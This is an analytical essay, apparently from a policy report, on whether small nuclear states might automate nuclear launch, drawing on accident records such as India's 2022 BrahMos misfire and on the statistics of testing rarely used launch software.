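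Weak warning would matter more for a machine that fired when it detected incoming missiles than for one that waited for nuclear explosions. The first would need radars or satellites good enough to tell an attack from a satellite, a test or a flock of birds, while the second could use seismometers and radiation detectors, which almost any state could obtain. But those sensors would miss the precise conventional missiles with which South Korea plans to kill the Northern leadership, so North Korea would need a less specific trigger, such as a loss of contact with Pyongyang.

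North Korea's public statements about artificial intelligence so far provide little evidence that it is automating launch. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim called for AI and space technology to serve national defence at the Workers' Party congress in 2026. The instruction was general and could lead to better drones or missile guidance without affecting the launch decision.

### Pakistan, India and Israel

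Pakistan is the closest comparison, because it also faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces and, on Lee's account, has weak early warning. Its central control of the weapons probably loosens in a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan may then send its short-range nuclear weapons out to join conventional forces. If so, its response to the danger of being cut off is to move weapons towards people who can use them. Short-range weapons near a moving front would also suit a preset plan poorly, since somebody has to know where the enemy is.

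India relies on a line of succession. Its nuclear doctrine, published in January 2003, allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation. The government announced at the same time that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation in all eventualities. This resembles what Smith and Bernstein call devolution, which they consider the most dangerous arrangement for Kim politically. An Indian prime minister can name a deputy without inviting a coup, so India can leave retaliation to a human successor if a strike kills its leader. That may be too risky for North Korea. India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation also makes speed less important, as long as some weapons and some leaders survive.

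Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on who or what may launch them. It has been quicker to use AI in conventional war. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The army disputed this account. Even if it is accurate, it concerns a war the government had already chosen to fight, in which the need to decide on thousands of separate strikes creates pressure to automate. A nuclear launch is a single decision, over which Israel's leaders have kept unusually tight control.

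None of the three governments has publicly claimed to have an automated launch system, though any of them could have a secret project. Where their known arrangements address the danger of decapitation, they rely on people.

### Fear, money and the Soviet precedent

The lack of a confirmed automated launch system in India, Pakistan or Israel is very weak evidence that none exists, because all three have secretive nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union put Perimeter on duty in the mid-1980s and kept it out of public view for most of a decade, until Blair described it publicly in 1993. A small state could also keep a working system secret.

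North Korea's silence about automated launch is a bit more informative, because it would have a strong reason to advertise such a system. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to reassure its own leaders, which it could do in secret, whereas Kim's government is trying to frighten foreign ones. It has published the law, named its command system and released pictures of Kim supervising drills, but it has not shown a machine that retaliates without him. An ambiguous law may be the easier option, since South Korean and American planners have to allow for a dead hand whether or not one exists. This closely fits Schwartz and Horowitz's point that states without such a system have a reason to claim they have one.

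The one system known to have come close to automatic launch belonged to the Soviet Union, which had more warheads than any of the states in this section. That is hard to explain if automation is mainly a remedy for having few weapons. Like North Korea, the Soviet Union feared that an attack would kill the people who give the orders. This fits the conditional view fairly well, particularly the version in which a ruler who fears both foreign attack and disloyal officers would rather automate launch than delegate it.

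The explanation fits Pakistan and North Korea less well. Pakistan has both fears to some degree, but nothing public suggests that it has automated launch. Kim has both fears more strongly than almost any other leader, yet in 2026 his government wrote the delegation of launch authority to people into its constitution. He may never use that power, but a ruler who wanted to automate launch because he distrusted his officers would be expected to avoid publicizing that he could delegate to people.

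Another explanation for the Soviet Union's near-automated launch system is that it could afford one. Perhaps several small nuclear states want a similar system but can't build one, or can't build one they would trust. If so, their present restraint is weak evidence of their attitude to risk, and cheaper sensors and software could end it. Because only one near-automated system is on record, nobody can separate the effect of fear from the effect of money.

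If North Korea conducted two linked launches like those American intelligence tracked in 1984, with no order from Kim in between, that would be better evidence of automated launch than the laws it has published so far.

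## Accidents on record, and whether new nuclear states learn from experience

Outsiders can't inspect a secret launch system, but they can look at how a country handles its other weapons. Pessimists expect newer and poorer nuclear states to handle them badly, because these states have had less time and money to develop a safety culture, meaning habits of reporting errors, questioning procedures and putting safety ahead of output or rank. India's accidental firing of a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 is an unusually well-documented test of that expectation.

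### A missile fired by mistake

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Kimball gives its range as 300 to 500 kilometres in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. It carried no warhead, but nobody watching it on radar could have known that, and a Pakistani official quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* called the missile nuclear-capable.

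India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, killing no one. Pakistan's air defence centre detected the missile at 6:43 p.m., while it was still over India, according to the Pakistani military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). It then turned towards Pakistan. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that it came from Suratgarh in Rajasthan and fell near the city of Mian Channu, and The Wire reports that it travelled more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan.

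India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan made it public. The defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the release happened during an inspection. He said India's safety procedures were of the highest order but the government was reviewing them, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022). In August the air force gave a different explanation, saying that a court of inquiry (an internal military investigation) had found that three officers deviated from standard procedures. Kadidal (2022) reports that all three lost their posts.

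More details emerged because one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. The air force told the judges that its inquiry had examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. The air force's account, combined with the charges against Sharma set out in *Brahmos Missile Misfire* (Thapliyal, 2023), is roughly as follows.

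1. A squadron carries out a simulation exercise during an inspection, with live missiles loaded on a mobile launcher.
2. The crew leaves the missiles' "combat connectors" plugged into the launcher's junction boxes. The procedure requires someone to unplug them before the convoy moves.
3. Members of the combat crew know that the connectors are still attached, but do not intervene.
4. The launcher's commander launches a missile.

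The connectors explain how the missile could fire, but not why the commander launched it. The most likely explanation is that he was practising and thought the missiles were disconnected, though the published filings don't confirm this.

Sharma, the squadron's engineering officer, says he was trained only in maintenance. He argues that the written procedure didn't make clear who should unplug the connectors after a missile check, and that his commanding officer changed the exercise from one missile to three without telling him. He also complains that the air force chose engineering officers for their specialist training or experience but had no such criteria for the officers who operated the launchers. Sharma has an interest in blaming the procedure, but if it was as vague as he says, dismissing people would not fix it.

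The government dismissed Sharma under a section of the Air Force Act that let it avoid a court martial. His lawyer said that a court martial would have exposed a failure of policy. The government's lawyer replied that Sharma had to show bad faith, and told the court that the accident "could've led to a situation of war". He also said that three other officers had faced similar action, which would make four, one more than the air force had announced. They included the commanding officer, so this case only partly fits Sagan's complaint that leaders blame junior operators. The judges refused to suspend Sharma's dismissal, according to the Delhi High Court's order in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023). The court's *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) shows that the case was still pending in April 2025 and that neither side had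 filed written submissions.

Pakistan did not fire back, but it demanded a joint investigation. When India closed the case in August, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the demand in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident*. Dawn quotes its statement as calling India's response "totally unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate". Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argues that India most likely fired the missile on purpose. That is hard to believe, since the launch embarrassed India and brought it no obvious benefit. But India's refusal to investigate jointly allowed such suspicions to persist.

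The accident suggests different lessons for different kinds of automation. A simple electronic lock that blocked launches during exercises might have prevented the accident. But a Pakistani system that fired on warning would have had minutes to classify an incoming missile of a type that can carry a nuclear warhead.

### Two airliners

Air defence crews, like nuclear warning centres, have to decide quickly whether something on a screen is an attack. Iran and the United States have each shot down an airliner after getting this wrong, which allows a rough comparison between a weaker military and a very strong one. Neither crew was handling nuclear weapons, and Iran has none, so the comparison concerns safety culture in general.

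| | Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020 | Iran Air flight 655, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | An Iranian Revolutionary Guard missile crew near Tehran | The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* in the Persian Gulf |
| Deaths | 176 | 290 |
| Circumstances | Hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, when it expected retaliation | During a gun battle with small Iranian boats |
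| Official explanation | Misaligned launcher, failed communications and firing without permission | A crew under stress that misread correct data |
| First public account | Iran denied responsibility for three days | The Pentagon said it had shot down a fighter, then admitted the error the same day |
| Punishment | A court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison | None; the captain later received a medal for his period in command |

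Iran's civil aviation investigators said the missile crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it. The resulting 107-degree error made an airliner leaving Tehran seem to be approaching from another direction. The crew reported the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre, and the crew fired anyway. A Canadian government team doubted parts of this account. It found no evidence of a premeditated attack but blamed Iranian recklessness and incompetence, including the failure to close the airspace to civilian flights.

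The *Vincennes* had much better equipment. Its Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once, and its recordings showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stressed operators had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

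The American crew made much the same mistake despite having better technology and training. Automation could have prevented the crew's error about the airliner's descent, because a computer would have used the altitude readings directly. It would not have fixed the Iranian error, because a computer attached to the misaligned launcher would have received a false bearing. Iran's public response was worse, since it denied the shootdown until the evidence became overwhelming. The United States admitted its own within hours, but some of its early claims about the airliner's course and descent were wrong, and it punished nobody.

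### Errors in the largest nuclear forces

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had put a training scenario into the live warning computers. In a chapter of the book edited by Narang and Sagan, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller write that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was minutes from waking President Carter to discuss a nuclear response when he heard that the warning was a mistake. Officers had checked the underlying satellite and radar data and found no missiles.

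American air defence had seen this kind of error 17 years before 1979, when operators at Moorestown also mixed up practice and real warning. The 2022 BrahMos accident was probably the same kind of error, if the commander thought he was only simulating a launch. But a few cables were the last barrier to that launch, whereas in 1979 several groups of people still had to agree that an attack was real.

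NORAD responded sensibly by building a separate site for testing its software, but this did nothing about the faulty chip that caused the false alarm of June 1980. The link between NORAD and the other command posts constantly sent test messages laid out like attack reports, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits, and the link had no routine check for corrupted messages. The fault recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce it. NORAD then changed the test messages and added the missing checks.

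In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He did not trust the new system, and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, a judgment about strategy that did not come from the data on his screen. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

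Some errors in large nuclear forces are much more mundane. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed this. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

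A Defense Science Board review led by Larry Welch, a retired general, blamed a long decline in the air force's attention to its nuclear mission after the Cold War. By then the United States had more than sixty years of experience with nuclear weapons, but most of the people handling them at Minot had started their careers when the mission was a lower priority. Safety culture can therefore decay in an old, rich force as well as be missing in a new one.

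### What happens to people who make mistakes

An organisation can't fix errors that its members conceal, so how it treats people who make or report errors may matter more than how often errors happen. A public example is the failed launch of a new 5,000-ton destroyer at the North Korean port of Chongjin in May 2025, which Kim Jong Un watched. Workers tried to launch the ship sideways, but the stern slid off first, the bow stuck on the slipway, and the ship ended up on its side.

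State media reported the accident the next day. Kim called it a "criminal act" caused by carelessness and irresponsibility, and the authorities detained the shipyard's chief engineer, other managers and a senior official of the munitions industry. Kim ordered the ship repaired before a party meeting in late June, and the navy launched it again three weeks after the accident.

North Korea's openness is surprising, though Kim and many others had seen the accident and foreign satellites could photograph the wreck. The punishments suggest that an engineer who found a less visible fault would have good reason to keep quiet. They may also make engineers more careful, as Waltz would expect, but fear works best on mistakes that people can avoid by paying attention and does little to prevent an unexpected interaction between two pieces of software. The deadline added pressure to finish the repairs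 quickly. This evidence comes from a shipyard, and outsiders know almost nothing about how the forces that handle warheads treat errors.

Mature powers have also punished the wrong people. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. He believed the faults in their satellite system had embarrassed them. The United States did better after Minot. Investigators published their findings, and several commanders lost their posts. In 2008 the defence secretary removed the air force's civilian head and its top general after learning that the service had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

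India falls between these cases. It announced its findings and punished senior people, and a court let a dismissed officer challenge the official account. But the full inquiry remains secret, and the public knows about the connectors mainly because Sharma sued. North Korea has no comparable independent court. These differences depend more on politics than on how long a country has had nuclear weapons, which fits the conditional view better than a simple division between old and new states.

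### Why a raw count misleads

The public record contains far more American nuclear accidents than Indian or Pakistani ones. But outsiders hear about only some accidents, and the United States has had many more opportunities for accidents, so the difference does not show that India and Pakistan are safer.

Suppose a large force moves its weapons 10,000 times a year and has one accident in every 10,000 movements, while a small force moves its weapons 100 times a year and has one accident in every 1,000 movements. The large force has an accident every year and the small force has one every ten years, even though each of the small force's movements is ten times as likely to cause an accident. If outsiders learn of half the large force's accidents but only a tenth of the small force's, they will hear of one every two years from the large force and one every hundred years from the small force.

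Bell and Miller cite estimates that Pakistan had 15 to 20 warheads in 2000 and about 160 in 2020. If the arsenal grew steadily, Pakistan accumulated about 1,800 warhead-years (one warhead kept for one year) over that period. The US arsenal, at its present size, accumulates as many in about four months. Twenty years without a publicly known nuclear accident in Pakistan is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

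American history gives a rough idea of how often to expect accidents. Bell and Miller cite a count of 31 accidents involving American nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Declassified US stockpile figures add up to about 300,000 warhead-years for those two decades, so the rate was roughly one accident per 10,000 warhead-years. A Pakistani arsenal with the same rate would have had about an 83 percent chance of getting through those twenty years without an accident, and still about a 40 percent chance if its rate were five times as high.

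Warheads don't all face the same dangers, however. Many of the American accidents involved bombers in flight, and a warhead stored in a vault faces little of that risk. A fair comparison would match each kind of accident with the activity that can cause it.

| Kind of failure | Suitable denominator |
|---|---|
| Dropped, burned or crashed weapon | Flights, road movements and maintenance jobs with a live weapon |
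| False alarm | Days of operation for each warning system, counted separately in calm and crisis |
| Unauthorised or mistaken launch | Hours during which a crew could physically launch |
| Wrong launch decision by software | Occasions on which the system received data that could have triggered it |

Accident counts are also hard to compare between countries. A Senate investigation counted 147 false indications of a possible threat that led American officers to hold a conference between January 1979 and June 1980. A country with no recorded conferences of this kind may have excellent sensors, very few sensors, or officers who don't record them. Anyone comparing countries would have to use the same definition of an accident and estimate how many each country conceals. No nuclear state publishes enough information for this, and small ones publish much less than the United States.

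Dividing accidents by activity can also hide the benefit of reducing that activity. The number of American accidents in Bell and Miller's figures fell from 19 in the 1950s to 12 in the 1960s and then to one between 1970 and 1980. Part of the fall probably came from the 1968 decision to stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Fewer flights could have made the country much safer even if the number of accidents per flight stayed the same. With automated launch, a state could instead cut its errors per hour and still face more danger overall, because keeping missiles ready to receive an automatic order adds hours in which a mistake can launch them.

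### Do nuclear states learn?

Waltz hoped that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would give states time to learn to live with them. Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the studies of automation discussed above, tested a related idea in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009). He used data on disputes since the Second World War in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He mainly asked whether the challenged state responded with military action, and how this varied with how long each side had possessed nuclear weapons.

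Horowitz found that new nuclear states seemed the most dangerous and that their behaviour moderated with experience. He suggests that leaders learn by trial and error which disputes their weapons can help them win, while their rivals learn how seriously to take them. This gives some support to proliferation pessimists, who can cite the dangerous early years, and to optimists, who can say that the danger passes.

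His measure counts years, which are only a rough guide to learning, because an uneventful year adds as much experience as 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union account for much of the long experience, so anything else that calmed their rivalry could be mistaken for learning. The study also concerns how governments behave in disputes, and a government could become very cautious about threatening its neighbours while its technicians kept making the same mistakes with cables.

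Bell and Miller doubt even the diplomatic part of the argument. They point out that nuclear weapons may weaken the incentive to learn, since a state that can deter invasion can make mistakes and survive. Secrecy keeps relevant information from people who could learn from it. Nuclear weapons also tend to stay in the background of a crisis, so leaders can rarely tell what difference the weapons made. A state that does learn may still draw a dangerous conclusion.

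India and Pakistan illustrate the last problem. Both at first stored their nuclear weapons in separate parts, and in February 1999 they agreed to work on reducing the risk of nuclear accidents and miscalculation. A few months later they fought over Kargil, in disputed Kashmir, after Pakistani forces seized positions on the Indian side. Pakistan had to withdraw, but Bell and Miller argue that it kept using its nuclear weapons as a shield for attacks by militants. India concluded that it needed to show more willingness to escalate. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory, and it now keeps some weapons assembled and at higher readiness.

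Secrecy made it harder for Pakistan to learn from Kargil. The government pretended that insurgents had started the fighting. It held no official inquiry, largely because it feared the military would oppose one. Naeem Salik, a Pakistani scholar whom Bell and Miller quote, says that secrecy had earlier discouraged even private discussion of command, control and safety within the armed forces. Pakistan had access to decades of American and NATO writing on nuclear doctrine, yet its own doctrine lagged well behind its weapons.

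An optimist could reply that India and Pakistan may have become wiser about avoiding nuclear war while taking more risks below that level. Neither the 1999 war nor the 2019 air strikes led to nuclear use. Bell and Miller's evidence better supports the claim that the two countries did not learn the restraint optimists predicted than the claim that they learned nothing.

Their evidence also gives less reason for pessimism about accidents than about strategy. They credit the superpowers with some progress, including electronic locks, a hotline between leaders, and agreements on accidental war and incidents at sea. American weapon accidents became rarer, though three Soviet submarines exploded or caught fire in the 1980s and false alarms continued on both sides. Technical faults are probably easier to learn from than diplomatic crises, because an engineer can often find the broken part and test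 the repair, while nobody can rerun the Kargil conflict without nuclear weapons to see whether it ends differently.

### An old force with a new machine

A state that automates launch may have decades of experience with nuclear weapons and none with its new system. The false alarm that Petrov handled came 34 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, but about a year after the satellites that raised it went on combat duty. The training-scenario alarm came in 1979, after NORAD had brought new computers into service that year. In October 1960, 15 years after the United States built its first nuclear weapons, a newly operational American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack.

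These examples are a small, selective sample, and Minot shows that experienced crews can also fail with familiar equipment. But they suggest that the age of an arsenal is a poor guide to the reliability of its warning system. Similarly, the BrahMos crew violated a procedure that dated from March 2021, a year before the accident and more than two decades after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

Some experience would carry over to automated systems. A state that had kept honest records of its false alarms could test a new program on the old data to see whether it made the same mistakes. It could write rules against known causes of false alarms, such as exercises run on live equipment, and require confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Inspectors who were used to challenging senior officers could also challenge software engineers. High reliability theory would predict that experience carries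 over best in states that already had such habits, whether their arsenals were new or old.

Experienced operators also know things they have never written down. A radar operator may have learned over several winters what a certain kind of interference looks like, and an officer may know which colleague to ring when two reports disagree. If a machine takes over their work, they get less practice, and their successors may never acquire the skill. Fewer and fewer of the people expected to overrule the machine would then have ever done the work themselves. A long quiet period could make this worse, as it did at Minot.

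A good record with human officers in control could even be harmful if leaders treated it as evidence that automated launch would be safe. Fifty years without a mistaken launch by officers is weak evidence of how often software would launch by mistake. Military organisations also don't reliably carry lessons from one automated system to another. American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, 15 years after the *Vincennes* shootdown showed how badly a crew and an air defence computer could work together.

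A new nuclear state would have fewer old habits to lose, but it couldn't rely on crews who knew how to do the work by hand. Its best hope of avoiding old mistakes would be to learn from other countries, but Bell and Miller explain why this is difficult even for ordinary safety devices. The United States interpreted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as preventing it from helping Pakistan with electronic locks, and Pakistan might reasonably have suspected that American safety advice would make its weapons harder to use in a crisis. Foreign launch software would be far more suspect, because it could contain a hidden way to disable the whole arsenal.

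The most useful information would be the maintenance and fault records from Perimeter, the only system of its kind known to have served for decades, but Russia hasn't published them.

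## What sparse testing can show about an automated command system

Without Perimeter's records, a small state that wanted an automated launch system would have to rely on its own tests. Optimists expect such a state to reject the system unless its engineers can show that a false launch is very unlikely. How much they can show depends on how many tests they run and how closely the tests resemble a war.

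### Why small forces test less

Test-firing a missile uses it up. Firing three long-range missiles a year takes 15 percent of a force of 20, but less than 1 percent of a force of 400. Publicly announced flights give a rough idea of the difference. North Korea flew its Hwasong-18 intercontinental missile three times in 2023, and India flew its longest-range missile, the Agni-V, about ten times between April 2012 and March 2024. By the end of 2023, the US Navy had flown its Trident II successfully more than 190 times.

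These flights mostly show whether a missile works when someone fires it. They reveal little about the command system unless the order travels through it as it would in a war. North Korea has publicised at least three command drills since March 2023, though it may have held others in secret.

A small state may also have few sensors. With one or two radars, it collects fewer examples of satellites, birds and interference that might look like an attack, and it has less other data to check them against.

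Realistic exercises can frighten a neighbour. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise for its command posts. Horowitz and colleagues report that Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces because it feared the exercise was the start of a nuclear attack. A full rehearsal of a dead hand might look worse, since the capital would fall silent while crews prepared missiles for launch. India and Pakistan share a border, so each would have very little time to work out that the other was only practising.

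### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a system has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

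If an automated command system passes all n independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure probability were higher than this limit, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability | Approximation, 3/n |
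|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | too few trials to use it |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If a system passes ten trials, we still can't rule out that it fails a quarter of the time. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, and the system might be almost perfect.

Engineers can run far more simulated trials than live launches because simulations don't use up missiles. Littlewood calculates in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that 99 percent confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For a probability below 1 in 10,000, the number rises to about 46,000. British engineers ran a test of that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, and a small state could afford to do the same with its launch software.

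A system that runs continuously needs a different calculation, because the danger is that it fires when nobody has attacked. If false triggers occur at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/T, so ten years without a false trigger show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 30 percent a year. Showing that it is below 1 percent, the limit in the earlier invented example, would take about 300 years without one.

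Even if Perimeter had been switched on throughout its first 25 years of service and had never triggered falsely, that record would show only that its rate of false triggers was below 12 percent a year. Littlewood's simpler rule of thumb is that a system which has run for a certain time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing.

In principle, 300 systems running for one year would provide as much evidence as one system running for 300 years. But a small state would have only a few copies of its system, all running the same software on nearly the same sensor data, so a signal that caused an error in one would probably cause the same error in the others.

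Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear states to agree on a much stricter limit, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Showing that a system meets this limit by operation alone would take 30 million system-years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe a similar problem for an aircraft control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once.

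### Why the real limit may be worse

These formulas assume that someone notices every failure. Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A launch system's clean record is weak evidence of safety if its crew have reason to hide failures.

Evidence of reliability also builds up only while the software stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood recommends that cautious engineers treat repaired software as new and count only its failure-free running since the last change. A government that updated its launch software every five years would never have more than five years of evidence, which would not rule out a false trigger every 20 months. Engineers can't realistically find every fault beforehand either. Littlewood cites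 a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

The assumption that trials are independent is also doubtful. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which failures can cluster. Suppose a system fails in 10 percent of trials. If the trials are independent, it has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 in a row. But if each failure has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to about 65 percent. If the first result always repeats, 30 trials provide no more evidence than one.

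Launch-system failures could easily cluster in a crisis. Most trials take place in peacetime, with working power supplies and scenarios the designers anticipated. If jamming or a damaged network makes the software fail, it may keep failing for as long as the crisis lasts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors need other evidence to rule out clustering as an explanation for a clean test record, and that testing alone might take an infeasible number of trials.

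The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real crises. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to fire back because it believes it is under attack. Software can flag unusual activity, but its designers can't check what the activity means because they have no past attacks to compare it with.

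Sparse testing is less of a problem for tasks that depend on physics. SIPRI notes that AI can be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land but may fail when it has to infer intentions. Perimeter's sensors had to detect whether a nuclear explosion had occurred, and past nuclear tests provide real examples. A small state worried about conventional decapitation would need a machine that can decide whether the capital has fallen silent because the leaders are dead or because the network has failed, and there are no comparable examples for that decision.

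### Testing the parts separately

An optimist can reply that engineers usually show a complicated machine is safe by testing its parts and working out how they could fail together, not by running it for centuries. Saltini and Pan recommend a method from civil nuclear power called an event tree, which starts with a fault, such as an AI system reporting a missile that doesn't exist, and traces what happens if each safeguard catches or misses it. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the chance that the fault leads to a launch.

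Suppose false warnings occur once a year and three independent safeguards stand between a false warning and a launch. The risk of a mistaken launch would stay near 1 in 10 million a year if each safeguard failed about once in 215 times. Engineers could demonstrate that failure rate with roughly 650 failure-free trials of each safeguard, or fewer than 2,000 in all, instead of 30 million years of operation. Even a poor state could probably run that many trials.

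Engineers can also analyse simple rules without running them thousands of times. A rule with three yes-or-no inputs (whether the sensors detect an explosion, whether contact with the leadership is lost, and whether anyone has ordered a halt) has eight combinations of inputs, and an engineer can check them all in an afternoon. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler stress that designers have to plan for this kind of analysis and keep the number of interacting components low. That favours a short set of fixed rules over a learned model.

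Littlewood suggests a way to combine testing with proof. Sizewell B has a protection program of about 100,000 lines, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired system. If the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed, and the simple system has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any flaw, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million. This assumes that a flaw in the simple system doesn't make the program more likely to fail. Testing the two systems together could not prove a figure that low.

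A launch system could similarly use a simple hard-wired lock to block any launch order that fails a basic check. The comparison with a reactor is imperfect, though. A reactor can usually shut down if either protection system detects trouble, and a mistaken shutdown costs money. But a lock that mistakenly blocks retaliation defeats the purpose of a dead hand, so a frightened government would be tempted to give its officers a way to bypass it.

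### What separate tests miss

The event-tree calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently, but they are vulnerable to the common-mode errors that worry Sagan. If one false warning in a thousand coincided with a power failure that disabled all three, the yearly risk would be ten thousand times the target, even though each safeguard could easily pass its own 650 trials.

Butler and Finelli show how hard such errors are to detect. They consider a program written in three versions by separate teams, with the versions voting on each answer. Each version fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 3,800 years. But if two versions failed together about once in 11 years, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

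Separate teams make related mistakes. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. According to Littlewood, this is partly because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder to handle than others. In a launch system, the hard inputs are likely to come from a confusing crisis.

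A formal proof is also limited, because it shows only that a program meets its specification. The rule with eight combinations could meet its specification and still classify an accident with one of the country's own warheads as an attack. Checking every combination wouldn't reveal the problem, because each result would match what the designers had specified.

Component tests are still worth doing because they can find faulty chips, bad sensors and obvious programming errors, and the event tree can show where another safeguard would help most. But these methods can't establish that the overall risk is as low as proliferation optimists expect rulers to demand. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method has particular trouble with human error, organisations and safety culture, and that countries may be unable to measure the risk confidently at all.

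### A system that is usually switched off

A small state could leave its system off until a crisis, as Soviet planners intended with Perimeter. Suppose it switches the system on for two weeks every ten years. If the system would launch falsely at a rate of 10 percent a year while running, the average risk is about 0.04 percent a year. This reduction in risk is probably the best argument for such a system over one that is always on.

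But a state gains little experience with a system it seldom runs. After 30 years and three crises, the state would have only six weeks of operation on record. By the same arithmetic as for three trials, three crises without a false launch are consistent with a risk of up to 63 percent in the next one. The true risk may be tiny, but the government couldn't know this from the record. Crises may also produce more false triggers than ordinary weeks, since forces are moving, exercises may be under way and an enemy may be jamming communications.

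The government could instead run the software all the time with its launch connection removed, and record each time it would have fired. This would provide useful evidence about false alarms in peacetime, with little danger if the connection really was removed. India's BrahMos accident is a warning against assuming that it was. Running the software in peacetime would also not test how it behaves in a crisis.

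### How much the size of the arsenal matters

No state has tested its full nuclear command system in a real nuclear attack. The number of such tests, n, is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the probability of failure for either the United States or North Korea. A large arsenal therefore doesn't solve the hardest testing problem.

Test and sensor records help answer the easier questions about an automated command system. A large nuclear state can check its simulations against many missile flights and run new warning software on decades of sensor data. The false indications of attack that American officers conferred about in 1979 and 1980 would be valuable test cases. A state with few sensors may have no such archive, and it may not know whether its simulated radar data is realistic.

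A state with few weapons can still get test data from an ally. Britain uses the same Trident II missile as the United States and can learn from American flights. North Korea has no known partner that shares test records on this scale. A small force may also have fewer sites to connect, which makes the system easier to examine. An isolated state with a small arsenal and short warning times is at the greatest disadvantage, because it has little test data and little time for a person to check the software's output.

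AI models may make software cheaper and help a small nuclear programme make up for a shortage of programmers. Models whose weights anyone can download can already write code, and the programme could run one itself without sending secrets to a foreign company. The model could also generate thousands of test scenarios. This is an inference from what such models do in ordinary programming, and no public evidence shows that a nuclear state has used one for launch software. A model can't supply data from nuclear attacks that never happened, and three versions of the software written by the same model might share even more mistakes than versions by separate human teams. Cheaper software might also lead a government to build a more complicated system than its engineers can check.

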